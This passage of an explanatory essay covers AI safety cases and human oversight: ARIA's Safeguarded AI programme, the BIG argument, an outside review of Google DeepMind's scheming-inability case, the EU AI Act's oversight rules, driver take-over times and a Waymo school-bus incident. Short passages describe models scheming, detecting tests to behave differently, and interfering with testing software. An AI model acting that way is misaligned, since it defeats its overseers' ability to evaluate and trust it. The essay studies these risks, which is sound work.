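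The record is good evidence that a proof can fail to address the main danger. It is weaker evidence about which step will cause the most trouble in AI, because a large model is much harder to verify than aircraft software.

### What became of Guaranteed Safe AI

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) launched a programme called Safeguarded AI to develop these ideas. ARIA planned to train specialised AI systems that could build world models and proofs. It also hoped to create agreement that developers should deploy powerful AI only behind a verified "gatekeeper".

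ARIA dropped the training part in November 2025. David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general models were improving faster than expected and would soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway. Ammann's revised plan for the programme, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), reports that ARIA moved the £18 million for training into tools for mathematical modelling and proof. Ammann also thinks timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

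The programme now focuses first on cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect connections between power grids, water systems and other infrastructure. An American military research programme called HACMS had already put verified software into real vehicles, including a manned helicopter. The verified parts withstood sustained attempts to break into them.

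A verified firewall would be valuable, but it is conventional software. Proving that it works would show that AI can help engineers assure such software, but it would not show that anyone can assure the AI itself. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concludes that current methods cannot give strong assurance about how the most advanced AI systems behave, though further research may help.

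The two sides also have more in common than their slogans suggest. Ammann hopes eventually to certify machines that combine a main controller, a monitor and a backup, which is the runtime assurance that Bloomfield and Rushby recommend. She also expects that, as proofs become easier to produce, trust will depend increasingly on their specifications and assumptions, which people will have to examine carefully. Bloomfield and Rushby consider this the hardest part of the work.

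### Upstream and downstream safety

Safety researchers McDermid, Jia and Habli draw a related distinction between upstream and downstream safety. Upstream safety concerns what a model can do, such as help somebody make a biological weapon, before anyone has chosen a use for it. Downstream safety concerns the harm a product can do in a particular setting. A humanoid robot, for example, poses different risks in a care home than in a factory.

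The distinction between upstream and downstream dangers differs from the one between safe AI and safe use of AI. For example, a developer can reduce an upstream danger by restricting who may use a model, without changing the model itself, and a hospital can reduce a downstream danger by retraining a model for its own patients.

People who work on upstream safety can borrow the habit of tracing the complete route from cause to harm. Habli and colleagues note that a model cannot produce a biological weapon by itself. Somebody has to want one and have the materials and equipment to act on the model's advice. Setting out these steps shows where controls outside the model could help, such as checks on people who buy dangerous materials.

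Downstream engineers can reuse other people's tests for abilities that would be dangerous in almost any product. Habli and colleagues compare such abilities to common-cause failures, because one model may be part of thousands of systems. An important example is the ability to detect when it is being tested and behave differently. A hospital could run 3,000 trials without a failure and learn little from them, because the model might behave differently with real patients. Few hospitals have the expertise to test for this ability, so it makes sense for the developer and independent testers to do it once for everyone.

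### The BIG argument

Habli and colleagues combine the two kinds of safety in the BIG ("balanced, integrated and grounded") argument, a template for a safety case with four layers. Evidence from the lower layers supports claims in the layers above them.

The top layer concerns whether using the system is ethically acceptable. It covers the system's benefits, harms and effects on people's freedom to make their own choices, and whether these are distributed fairly across different groups. A road worker, for example, may face a risk from robotaxis without riding in one. The company would have to show that this combination of risk and benefit is acceptable.

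The second layer concerns the whole system in its setting, including what happens outside the conditions it was designed for. Habli and colleagues stress that engineers have to study how people actually work. In intensive care, the rules may require a written prescription before a nurse gives a drug, but in an emergency a doctor may ask the nurse to give it immediately and leave the prescription until later. An AI system that required an electronic prescription before continuing could delay urgent treatment, even if its model made no mistakes.

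The third layer covers models built for one purpose. Habli and colleagues illustrate it with a model that recommends doses of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, for patients with sepsis. A sudden change in dose can cause dangerously high or low blood pressure. Doctors had made changes of more than 0.75 micrograms per kilogram per minute between consecutive doses in 3% of cases, but the model recommended changes that large in 35%.

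The researchers then retrained the model with an extra penalty:

*λ* × max(|change in dose| − 0.75, 0)

The penalty is zero for changes up to 0.75 and grows steadily beyond that, and *λ* sets its weight relative to the model's other objectives. The model also received the relative change in dose as an input. Large changes fell to 8% of cases.

That is a big improvement, but still almost three times the doctors' rate. A guard could block every large change, but doctors sometimes made such changes, presumably for good reasons, so a strict limit might also block treatment that a patient needs. Retraining makes these conflicts less frequent, so the hospital would benefit from improving the model even if it also used a guard.

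The fourth layer covers general-purpose models. For each dangerous ability, the developer has to argue that the model lacks it or that controls keep the risk acceptable. Research on such arguments is still early, and Habli and colleagues say nobody has yet examined them independently.

The BIG argument is useful mainly because it makes people explain how a model's test result relates to someone getting hurt, but it does not supply the missing evidence. Its examples also come from different projects, so none covers one system through all four layers, and Habli and colleagues call for case studies to test the approach.

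### From a wildfire to a requirement

One of their examples shows how engineers can turn a hazard into numbers that a model has to meet. A satellite photographs a region, and a neural network on board looks for wildfires in the images. When it finds one, the satellite sends the location to a ground station, which passes the alert to the emergency services. The engineers identified two hazards and wrote four requirements:

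| Hazard | Requirement |
|---|---|
| The emergency services miss a fire | Locate the fire within 200 metres of its true position |
| The emergency services miss a fire | Report the fire within three hours of its start |
| The emergency services miss a fire | Find 95% of the active fires that the satellite's instrument captures |
| The emergency services go to a fire that does not exist | Raise no more false alarms than the current service, which averages 52 a month |

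Even a perfect network could not meet the first two requirements by itself. If the satellite flew at 600 kilometres, an error of 0.02 degrees in the camera's estimated direction would put the reported location off by about 210 metres. If the satellite passed over the region every 12 hours, it could detect only a quarter of fires within three hours of their start. To detect more fires in that time, the engineers would need more satellites or another source of alerts.

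The other two requirements depend mainly on the network. Suppose the satellite captures 200 fires and 100,000 image sections without fires each month. The network can then miss at most ten fires and raise false alarms on at most 52 of the sections without fires, or about 0.05%. A more sensitive network finds more fires but also raises more false alarms, so meeting one limit makes the other harder to meet.

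Developers can test numbers like these. By the 3/*n* rule, finding 60 fires in a row would support the 95% target with 95% confidence. About 5,800 empty sections without a false alarm would support the false-alarm limit. The tests would have to represent real use, including its mix of smoke, terrain and seasons.

The numbers still leave important choices open. The 95% target counts all fires equally, so a network could meet it while missing most of the fires near towns. It also excludes fires that the instrument does not capture, perhaps because of cloud. The limit on false alarms is based on the performance of an existing service and may allow more of them than fire crews can comfortably handle. Because each number is linked to a hazard, the fire service can see what the engineers assumed and challenge it.

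### An outside review of a Google DeepMind safety case

Upstream safety cases are newer, and outsiders have had few chances to examine one closely. Google DeepMind published a case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro, arguing that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing aims that its developers did not intend. The company reasoned that to cause such harm, the model would need to be as good at hiding its actions as the most skilled people and have a basic awareness of its own situation. The company's tests suggested that the model met neither condition.

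*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett et al., 2026) describes a review in which six people spent about a day a week for three months examining this reasoning. They tried to show that the system was unsafe, which helps to counter the confirmation bias that Leveson criticises in safety cases. They made their own list of ways the model could cause harm, checked each step of the argument, and wrote opposing arguments.

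They struggled to establish what the case covered. It did not define severe harm, so they chose their own threshold, which included losses above $1 billion or at least 100 deaths from one incident. It did not make clear whether "the model" included the tools and memory that people might connect to it. The case applied to use inside the company, but that could mean use by a small research team or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees.

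The tests also provided less evidence than their number suggested. Nine of the 11 tests of situational awareness largely measured whether the model noticed that it had to change a configuration file to finish its task. Barrett and colleagues estimated that there were effectively about three different tests. They judged the results moderate evidence that the model did not reliably show the behaviour being tested, but only weak evidence that it lacked situational awareness in real use.

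Better tests would not have been enough, in their view. They distinguish between product assurance, which examines the model, and assurance of the processes and organisation behind it. They give four reasons why a developer needs both:

- Test results apply to one version of a model, so the developer has to control every later change. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, although the underlying product was well established.
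- The testing software may be faulty, or a model with access to it may interfere with it. Somebody has to check the tests independently.
- Commercial pressure may lead a company to weaken its safeguards after the tests. Somebody needs the authority to stop a release.
- The people who design and interpret the tests have to be competent and free to report problems. Google DeepMind itself described some of its thresholds as "somewhat arbitrary".

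The first two reasons are particularly strong, because without version control and reliable testing software, nobody can tell whether the results describe the model in use. The other two are harder to turn into evidence. An assessor can check that a safety manager has the power to stop a release, but not that the manager will use it under pressure. Aviation has long required assurance of processes and organisations, but this did not prevent the 737 MAX crashes.

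The review also has limits. Barrett and colleagues could not tell whether Google DeepMind had used the case to decide on a release or published it as research, and they judged it by the stricter standard for a release. Their team included Bloomfield and used a method he and Rushby had developed, so their views on testing were not independent of the case for safe use of AI. They praised the company for publishing its reasoning and tests, and found its argument more explicit than most.

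They recommend that developers state how long a safety case is valid and which changes would invalidate it. This is especially important when the case depends on a model being unable to do something. If a case relies on a model lacking situational awareness, for example, developers still have a commercial reason to improve that ability because it can make the model more useful.

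## What counts as meaningful human oversight

Many safety cases rely partly on a person, such as a nurse who is expected to notice a strange dose or a remote operator who is expected to stop a car from pulling over onto somebody. A developer who counts this person as a safeguard has to explain what they can do and why it would prevent harm, which the usual phrase "a human in the loop" leaves out.

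### Control, oversight and intervention

Suppose an intensive-care unit uses an AI system to adjust the flow of a vasopressor through a pump. The pharmacist who sets the maximum dose and a nurse who can change the flow by hand both have control over the system. A senior doctor who reviews last week's doses for anything unusual is exercising oversight.

Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, distinguish control from oversight, drawing partly on research on company boards. That research defines control as the capacity to "initiate, constrain, circumscribe, or terminate action", and oversight as monitoring what others do without doing it oneself. Manheim and Homewood describe control as operational, taking place before or during use, and intended to prevent failures. They describe oversight as either a review afterwards or a matter of management and policy. It is mostly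 used to detect failures, repair the damage and give people incentives to prevent future failures.

The line between oversight and control is less clear while a system is running, because Manheim and Homewood also describe "active oversight", in which somebody watches the system and steps in. This is consistent with the distinction if watching counts as oversight and stepping in counts as control. It also fits their point that oversight can prevent harm only when the overseer has some control. If the senior doctor spots a dangerous pattern but cannot get anyone to change the pump's settings, the oversight does not prevent harm.

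An intervention is what an overseer does about a problem. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) counts correcting an output, halting a process, passing a case to someone else and retraining the system as interventions. An intervention is meaningful if it can improve the outcome, the overseer makes it on their own judgement, and it comes in time. It is not meaningful if a nurse presses "approve" without using any judgement, because the screen requires it, or corrects a dose too late, after the patient's heart has stopped.

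Manheim and Homewood suggest a simple measure of supervision, which multiplies coverage, detection and remediation. If nurses review 80% of dose changes, notice 70% of the dangerous ones they review, and correct 90% of those in time, they prevent about half of the dangerous changes:

0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.504

The measure is zero if any one of its three factors is zero. It ignores the harm that overseers do when they override a correct dose. Gaube and colleagues account for this harm in the most demanding of their three standards for oversight. The lowest standard requires people to take over when the AI fails or reaches its limits. The next also requires them to find its errors. The highest requires them to correct those errors and leave good outputs alone, so that people and AI together do better than either would alone.

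### Before, during and after

People can be involved at four points, and the pump shows how different these are:

| When | What the person does | Example | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before use | Sets limits | A pharmacist sets a maximum dose | A dose within the limit is wrong for this patient |
| Before each action | Approves or rejects it | A nurse confirms every new dose | The nurse confirms without checking |
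| During operation | Watches and can stop it | A nurse follows the patient's blood pressure and can take over | The nurse notices too late |
| Afterwards | Reviews and corrects | A doctor studies a month of doses and has the model retrained | The patient has already come to harm |

Some systems, such as a car's fuel injection, work too fast for anyone to approve or stop each action, so engineers have to set limits beforehand. This requires them to specify every situation in which the limits must hold, which is feasible for a fuel pump but much harder for a system that meets open-ended conditions. Reviewing actions afterwards works best where people can undo the damage, as when a bank reverses a fraudulent payment. A review can't undo a drug dose that a patient has already received, but it can still protect the next patient.

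Human oversight that works for one use may also stop working when the use changes. Manheim and Homewood give the example of a self-driving car that relies on someone inside to take over in heavy rain. If a family starts sending its children to school alone in the car, no one inside can take over, even though the software hasn't changed.

"In the loop" usually refers to the second row of the table, and "on the loop" to the third. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) describes people in the loop as active parts of the system's operating cycle, and people on the loop as supervisors who intervene only when necessary. These labels identify a person's place in the process but not what the person can do there. A nurse who works out each dose from the patient's chart and then compares it with the AI's is in the loop, and so is a nurse who taps "confirm" a hundred times a shift. The AI is advising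 the first nurse but has in effect replaced the second. "On the loop" similarly covers both a nurse at the bedside and one who watches 30 pumps from another room.

The labels also depend on where people draw the system's boundary. Manheim and Homewood describe an automated production line with an inspector at the end who rejects faulty products. The inspector oversees the system from outside if the system is only the line, but is in the loop, with the same job, if the system includes the inspector. Either description is acceptable as long as the company states what the inspector is meant to catch and how.

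Manheim and Homewood attribute part of the confusion to the idea of the loop, which comes from a four-stage military model of decisions: observe, orient, decide and act. People who sort systems by level of autonomy concentrate on who decides and who acts. But most of the complexity and most of the familiar failures of supervision arise in orienting, which means working out what is going on.

### From autonomous weapons to a philosophical account

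"Meaningful human control" became a slogan in the debate over autonomous weapons. Article 36, a British campaign group, began using it in 2013 to argue that people should control each individual attack. The word "meaningful" was meant to rule out cases where a soldier fires whenever a computer indicates a target, without knowing what the target is. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* connects meaningful human control to responsibility gaps, in which a machine does harm and nobody can fairly be held responsible.

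Diplomats could support the phrase without agreeing on what it required. In 2018, the philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven proposed an answer for autonomous systems in general. *Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026) summarises its two conditions as tracking and tracing.

Tracking means the system responds to the relevant human reasons. Road crews put cones across a freeway lane to protect the people working behind them. A robotaxi meets this condition if it stays out of the lane because of the cones, but not if it detects the cones and drives between them. The pneumonia network that relied on which hospital had taken an X-ray would also fail, even for patients it diagnosed correctly, because doctors want a diagnosis to depend on the patient's lungs.

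Tracing means that people can follow the system's conduct back to someone who can understand their own role in it and bear responsibility for the consequences. This person could be the operator, but could also be an engineer who designed the system or a manager who decided to use it.

On this account, a system can be under meaningful human control with nobody watching. For example, a plant's automatic shutdown system responds to dangerous pressure because engineers built it to, and they can explain and answer for what it does. A person can also approve every action of a system that is not under meaningful control. Separating control from supervision in this way is the account's main advantage over definitions based on having a human in the loop. Its main difficulty is the word "relevant", which does not settle whose reasons should prevail, or how far, when a robotaxi's passenger wants to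 arrive quickly and a road worker wants to stay alive. It is also hard to show which reasons a learned component responds to, because a component that relies on a shortcut can still give the right answers throughout a test.

Sterz and colleagues (2024) propose that a person can oversee a system effectively only with sufficient knowledge of the situation, the power to change what the system does or its effects, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. Gaube and colleagues include the first two in their definition of intervention, which requires an overseer to recognise when to act and be able to do so. The other two exclude people who know what to do and could do it, but won't. For example, an overseer who is exhausted or panicking may lack self-control, and one who only wants to clear the queue before the end of the shift has the wrong intentions.

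### Three hard cases

If a doctor signs an AI-written report without reading it, the tracing condition seems to be met, since a qualified person has accepted responsibility. The tracking condition is not met as far as this doctor is concerned, because the report would be the same even if the doctor disagreed with every line. This case shows why the philosophical account needs both conditions, since a signature alone can satisfy an auditor who looks only for someone responsible.

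The four conditions of Sterz and colleagues help explain what went wrong. The doctor had the power to correct the report and, with enough time, could have acquired the knowledge to do so. If the doctor had plenty of time, then the doctor's intentions did not fit the role. But if the hospital allowed only ten seconds per report, it prevented the doctor from acquiring that knowledge, and telling the doctor to be more diligent would not help.

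If an operator at a chemical plant can halt an AI controller but has no reliable readings from the reactor, pressing the stop button would be a guess, and an unnecessary shutdown has its own dangers. The plant may still be safe, and even under meaningful human control, if its automatic shutdown system is good. The engineers who designed that system and the managers who rely on it would then be responsible. The operator adds nothing, so the company should not count the button as a further safeguard.

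**Penalties for delay can weaken oversight.** Suppose an airline uses AI to judge from sensor data whether an engine is fit to fly. An engineer can overrule it and ground the aircraft, but loses part of a bonus for every late departure. The engineer has the knowledge and the formal power to intervene. The bonus can weaken the other two conditions, since even an engineer who cares about safety may clear the aircraft when a case is doubtful. Crick adds a relevant condition, that reviewers need genuine permission to act on their judgement.

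Here the engineer and the AI together respond to a human reason, but that reason is punctuality when it should be safety. Applying the tracking condition reveals this problem, which the list of personal qualities could miss. Tracing then leads to whoever designed the bonus. The problem is also hard to detect from the records, because an engineer may rarely overrule the AI out of fear or because the AI is rarely wrong.

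The three cases roughly match the three parts of Manheim and Homewood's measure. The doctor's coverage is zero, the operator detects nothing, and the engineer often fails to act on a problem. A company could truthfully describe all three people as humans in the loop.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act is the most prominent law to spell out what oversight involves. It applies the requirement to "high-risk" systems. According to the European Commission's *AI Act* page, these include AI safety components in critical infrastructure such as transport, and in products such as surgical robots. The text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires the provider, normally the company that develops the system, to supply it in a form that enables the people assigned to oversee it to do five things, as appropriate and proportionate:

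- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation, or stop it in a safe state

The first three items mainly concern knowledge and the last two power. Article 14 adds a rule for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border work.

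Article 14 is mostly a rule about design. The chemical plant's control room would breach it if the AI there counted as high-risk, because nobody can monitor a system without readings. The rule would not help the doctor, whose report was already readable. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This comes closer to addressing the engineer's problem, but a regulator would have to decide whether someone who loses money by using their authority really has it.

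The duty on automation bias has a similar weakness. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law concentrates on providers and does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. An on-screen warning may satisfy a duty to make nurses aware of the bias, but it does not reduce the workload on a ward where each nurse has too many pumps to watch.

None of this binds anybody yet. The duties for high-risk systems were due to start applying in August 2026, but the EU postponed them. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, gives these dates:

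| Kind of high-risk system | New date |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as safety components in critical infrastructure | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

The law firm Cuatrecasas says in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* that the second date covers the products in Section A of the Act's first annex. Cars and aircraft are in Section B, so their duties have to come from their own sector's rules. The preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made the changes, gives delays in writing technical standards and setting up national authorities as the reasons. By October 2026, European standards bodies had published only one of the standards, on quality management.

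The same regulation narrowed the scope of the rules. According to its preamble, an AI system has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Systems intended solely for purposes such as optimising performance or assisting users do not qualify. An AI controller sold only to increase a chemical plant's output might therefore fall outside Article 14, even though its mistakes could trigger emergency shutdowns. The regulation also weakened a general duty on training, so that companies no longer have to ensure that staff understand AI well enough, but must take measures to support that understanding.

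EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) reports that the main technical requirements for high-risk AI will move into the EU's existing machinery law. Someone who oversees a factory robot will therefore depend on how that law words those requirements.

### How aviation does it

Oversight rules can be more specific when they cover one kind of machine, as some do in aviation. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* (2026) requires officials who write European aviation rules for AI safety components to take the AI Act's requirements, including Article 14, into account. Rules for conventional autopilots are already much more specific. Under American airworthiness rules, each pilot must be able to disconnect the autopilot quickly, using a control they can reach while flying by hand. When the autopilot disconnects, each pilot must get a warning that is distinct from all others in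 the cockpit. If a pilot pushes against the controls without disconnecting the autopilot, it must not create a hazard. Manheim and Homewood add that these systems have specified altitude, speed and weather limits.

Article 14 of the AI Act mentions a "stop" button that halts a system in a safe state. An airliner has no such state in mid-air, so the aviation rule concentrates on passing control to a pilot. It can do this in detail because it assumes a trained, licensed pilot in a familiar kind of cockpit. The AI Act covers systems ranging from surgical robots to exam-marking software, so its requirements have to be more general, with the details left to standards that mostly do not exist yet.

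Even a detailed rule about human control does not guarantee that the people in control understand the situation. When ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France flight 447 in 2009, the autopilot disconnected and the pilots had full authority over the aircraft. They did not recognise that it had stalled, and all 228 people on board died.

### When a person's presence removes protection

Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, explains that since February 2026 British law has given people specific safeguards against significant decisions that a computer makes alone using their personal data. They can get information about the decision, make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. These safeguards do not apply if a person was meaningfully involved, even if AI strongly influenced the result. An organisation therefore has a reason to add a reviewer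 and call the review meaningful, so the definition of "meaningful" matters to the person affected.

Crick quotes the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, which concluded in September 2026 that the "mere presence of a 'human in the loop' is not enough". The committee wants reviewers to be informed and independent enough to reach a view that is not simply shaped by the system's output. This test is stricter than requiring the power to override the system, because a reviewer who sees the AI's answer first may never form a separate view. The committee was discussing decisions about people, such as benefits and policing decisions, but its test would suit a radiologist equally well.

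The committee's proposals are not law. They include a dedicated AI Bill, prior approval for high-risk systems and duties of care throughout the supply chain, according to Rijo (2026) in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI*. Privacy International reports in *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* that the government made no commitments by its deadline to respond.

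Huq argues that existing law demands more of public officials. In the *Tameside* case of 1976, the House of Lords held that a minister must take reasonable steps to obtain the information needed for a decision. Huq wants courts to extend this duty from the facts of a case to the AI system itself, so that an official who relies heavily on its recommendation would have to ask whether the system is suitable and reliable. But courts defer to officials on how much to inquire, and intervene only if no reasonable authority could have been satisfied with the inquiries made. An official who asked a few sensible questions would probably be safe from challenge, even if the answers were poor.

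### The overseer as a crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, and so protects the system and its makers. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Flight 447 was one of her examples. The public focused on the pilots' errors, and much less on how years of reliable automation had left them with little practice at flying by hand in such conditions.

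The Uber accident in Arizona shows how unevenly blame can fall. The test car's software failed to predict the path of a woman crossing the road, and Uber relied on a safety driver to brake in emergencies. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment, but prosecutors did not charge the company. Federal investigators found that the driver had been looking at a phone, but also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers badly and doing too little about the complacency that monitoring an automated car produces.

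Gaube and colleagues argue that poorly designed oversight can give people responsibility without the means to prevent harm. Contracts can put whole organisations in a similar position. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) found that large developers have far too much freedom to pass liability to the organisations that use their systems, which are often less able to identify the risks.

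Green, cited by Crick, reviewed 41 policies that require human oversight and concluded that they often depend on people doing things that the evidence suggests they cannot do reliably, and that the policies may give false reassurance about flawed systems. If so, some overseers will take the blame for failures they could not have prevented.

One reply is that this is an objection to bad oversight. The Uber driver could see the road and had a brake pedal, and a driver who was watching might well have prevented the death. It is reasonable to hold the driver partly responsible, and also to hold the company responsible for putting a person alone in a monotonous job without adequate supervision, since blaming one does not make the other less responsible.

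Removing the overseer might leave nobody responsible instead of moving responsibility to where it belongs. "Meaningful human control" was meant to close that gap. The tracing condition also does not justify scapegoating, since it requires a person who can understand their role and its consequences. An operator without readings does not meet that requirement, even if oversight is in their job description.

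These replies succeed in principle, but they depend on somebody checking the overseer's conditions before an accident, when a company has little incentive to find them inadequate. After an accident, an investigator can always identify a moment when the overseer might have acted. Manheim and Homewood therefore want developers to record, for each method of supervision, which risks it addresses, what the overseer does, which conditions it depends on, how it can fail and when somebody will review it. If a hospital had recorded that its nurses can check the pumps only when each has at most four patients, and a nurse with nine then missed a fatal dose, investigators could use the record to trace the failure to whoever set the staffing.

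## What a person needs in order to intervene in time

A hospital that wants to record when its nurses can catch a wrong dose has to know what catching one requires. Part of the answer concerns the nurse's attention, trust and skill. The rest concerns the situation, which has to provide six things:

| What the person needs | How it can be missing |
|---|---|
| A signal that something is wrong | A robotaxi enters a closed lane as if it were open, and nothing alerts anyone |
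| An independent view | A plant operator sees only the AI's own estimate of the pressure |
| Enough time | Cruise's remote staff connected within five seconds, but the car was already dragging a woman |
| Authority | A nurse has to reach a doctor by phone before changing a dose |
| A control that works | A stop button sends its command through the computer that has frozen |
| A safe state to move to | A remote agent can stop a car, but the car is on a railway crossing |

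Intervention requires all six of these conditions, so it can be a weak safeguard even when each one usually holds. If each held 95% of the time, independently of the others, all six would hold only about 74% of the time (0.95⁶).

The need for an independent view is easy to overlook because the person usually has a screen to look at. If the screen shows the AI's interpretation of its surroundings, it will omit any pedestrian the AI has missed, so the person will miss the pedestrian too. In the Cruise accident, the software registered a side impact, but someone watching the camera that showed the trapped woman's legs could have learned more than that.

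### The time budget

A person who intervenes has to notice the problem, understand it, decide what to do and do it. The system then needs time to respond. All of this has to take less time than the harm does:

notice + understand + decide + act + system response < time to harm

Suppose the pressure in a chemical reactor is 6 bar below the danger level and rising by half a bar a minute, which gives the operator 12 minutes. The operator takes two minutes to notice, five to find the cause, one to decide what to do and one to open the cooling valve, and the cooling takes two minutes to work. The total is 11 minutes, which is just enough. If the pressure rose twice as fast, the operator would have six minutes and would still be looking for the cause when the pressure reached the danger level.

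On a road, a driver may have only a few seconds to intervene. If a car is travelling at 30 metres per second, or about 67 miles an hour, it will reach an obstacle 120 metres ahead in four seconds, but the driver must brake well before then. Braking at 7 metres per second squared, which is hard braking on a dry road, the car needs 30²/(2 × 7) ≈ 64 metres to stop. That leaves 56 metres, which the car covers in under 1.9 seconds, for the driver to notice the obstacle, understand the situation, decide what to do and reach the brake.

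### How long drivers take

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies with 4,556 participants. It defined take-over time as the time from a warning, or an event that calls for action, until the driver brakes, steers or presses a button. The studies reported 520 averages for different groups and conditions, ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The mean of these averages was 2.72 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.45. The mean for urgent situations was 2.25 seconds.

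The closest match to the car in the example comes from an earlier review by Eriksson and Stanton, which Zhang and colleagues cite. Where drivers had four seconds before the car reached its limit, they took 2.05 seconds on average. Missing the deadline by a fifth of a second has serious consequences, as these calculations for the example show:

| Driver starts braking after | Where the figure comes from | Speed on reaching the obstacle |
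|---|---|---|
| 1.86 s | The latest moment that avoids a collision | 0 |
| 2.05 s | Average with a four-second budget | 9 m/s (20 mph) |
| 2.72 s | Average of all 520 results | 19 m/s (43 mph) |
| 3.61 s | Average for drivers holding a device | 27 m/s (61 mph) |

A driver might steer round the obstacle instead, but only if the next lane is free, and checking that also takes time.

Average response times understate the problem, because slower drivers may not respond in time even when the average driver does. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, warn that individuals could have taken much longer than the averages suggest, and that collisions are outliers in the distribution. In one experiment with a ten-second time budget, the median driver took 3.5 seconds and the slowest took 6.7. Zhang and colleagues also found that response times varied more in groups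 with longer averages, with a correlation of 0.82 between the mean and the standard deviation.

Take-over time also varies with the situation, so it isn't a fixed human limit. Drivers who had to brake for an obvious red stop sign took 0.87 seconds on average, well within the time available, but they had little to work out. Drivers who saw a 60-second countdown took 19.8 seconds, presumably because they saw no reason to hurry. Some of the spread therefore reflects how much time people thought they had.

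Nearly all of this evidence comes from simulators; only five of the 129 studies used a real car. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), a review of 100 articles, gives an average of 1.14 seconds for 1,143 take-overs that four manufacturers reported, which would leave the driver in the example time to spare. But the drivers in those take-overs were probably company testers whose job was to watch the road, and a commuter reading email is unlikely to respond as quickly.

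A driver can take over quickly and still respond badly. Liang and colleagues measure take-over time up to the driver's first deliberate input, usually when the steering wheel has turned by more than two degrees or the brake pedal has moved by more than 10%. A driver who reacts quickly but swerves into a lorry would still record a short take-over time.

Designers therefore have to allow more than the take-over time. Liang and colleagues divide the time budget into two parts:

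time budget = predicted take-over time + buffer

The buffer allows for errors in the prediction and gives the driver time to steady the car and complete the manoeuvre. Many experiments use a budget of seven seconds, although some researchers who tested it thought it too short. From the budgets that experimenters recommended, Liang and colleagues calculate an average take-over time of 2.65 seconds and an average buffer of 6 seconds. The total is 8.65 seconds, so a car travelling at 30 metres per second would have to detect that it needs help about 260 metres in advance.

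Even this may be too little time. Liang and colleagues list nine experiments that compared several time budgets. In six, the researchers recommended the longest one they tested. An experiment that compares four seconds with seven can't show that ten would be better. But if a request to take over comes too early, the driver may see nothing wrong, take it for a false alarm and ignore it.

### The school bus in Austin

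A case in Austin, Texas, shows that the other conditions still matter even when a car has already stopped and the person helping it can apparently look for as long as necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents and makes recommendations but cannot enforce them, is examining the case. Its *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account.

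At about 7:55 on the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus travelling west on East Oltorf Street stopped in the right-hand lane to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and both stop arms, the folding signs on the driver's side, were out. The street has two lanes in each direction and a turning lane, with no barrier between them. Texas law requires drivers to stop for a bus displaying these signals. It was daylight, the weather was clear and the road was dry.

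An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car's software sent a question to a remote assistance agent in Novi, Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed the bus before the agent answered "No". The Waymo car then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind followed. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and nobody was hurt.

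The software had correctly stopped, but the person's answer led it to pass the school bus illegally. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause, so the School Bus Fleet headline *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) overstates the investigators' findings. The published facts are still enough to check the case against the list of conditions.

The question was a poor signal to the agent because it combined two questions, whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were on. "No" could mean that the vehicle was not a school bus, that its lights were off, or perhaps only that the agent could not see them flashing. The wording also left out that "No" would release the car. A better question might be "Are the stop arms folded and the lights off?", with the car staying where it is unless the agent answers "Yes". An agent who was unsure,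 or who carelessly answered "No", would then leave the car standing, which might delay a passenger by perhaps a minute, whereas a wrong release could kill a child.

The NTSB has not published what was on the agent's screen, so it is unclear how good the agent's view was. Flashing lights are dark for part of each cycle, so a still picture or a very short clip could have shown them unlit. According to School Bus Fleet, Waymo has since been working with the school district on tests to understand the buses' lighting patterns. The three cars that passed beside the bus were between it and the Waymo car, and could have briefly hidden the stop arms. Seeing other drivers go past may also have suggested to the agent that the bus was not loading.

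The car was stationary and empty, so the agent had no physical need to hurry, but the company may have created some pressure. In a February 2026 letter to a Senate inquiry, Waymo wrote that it measures agents by "correctness and handling time", and that the average request takes "a matter of seconds". Handling time is reasonable to measure when other cars are waiting, but it also gives an agent a reason not to watch the bus for another ten seconds.

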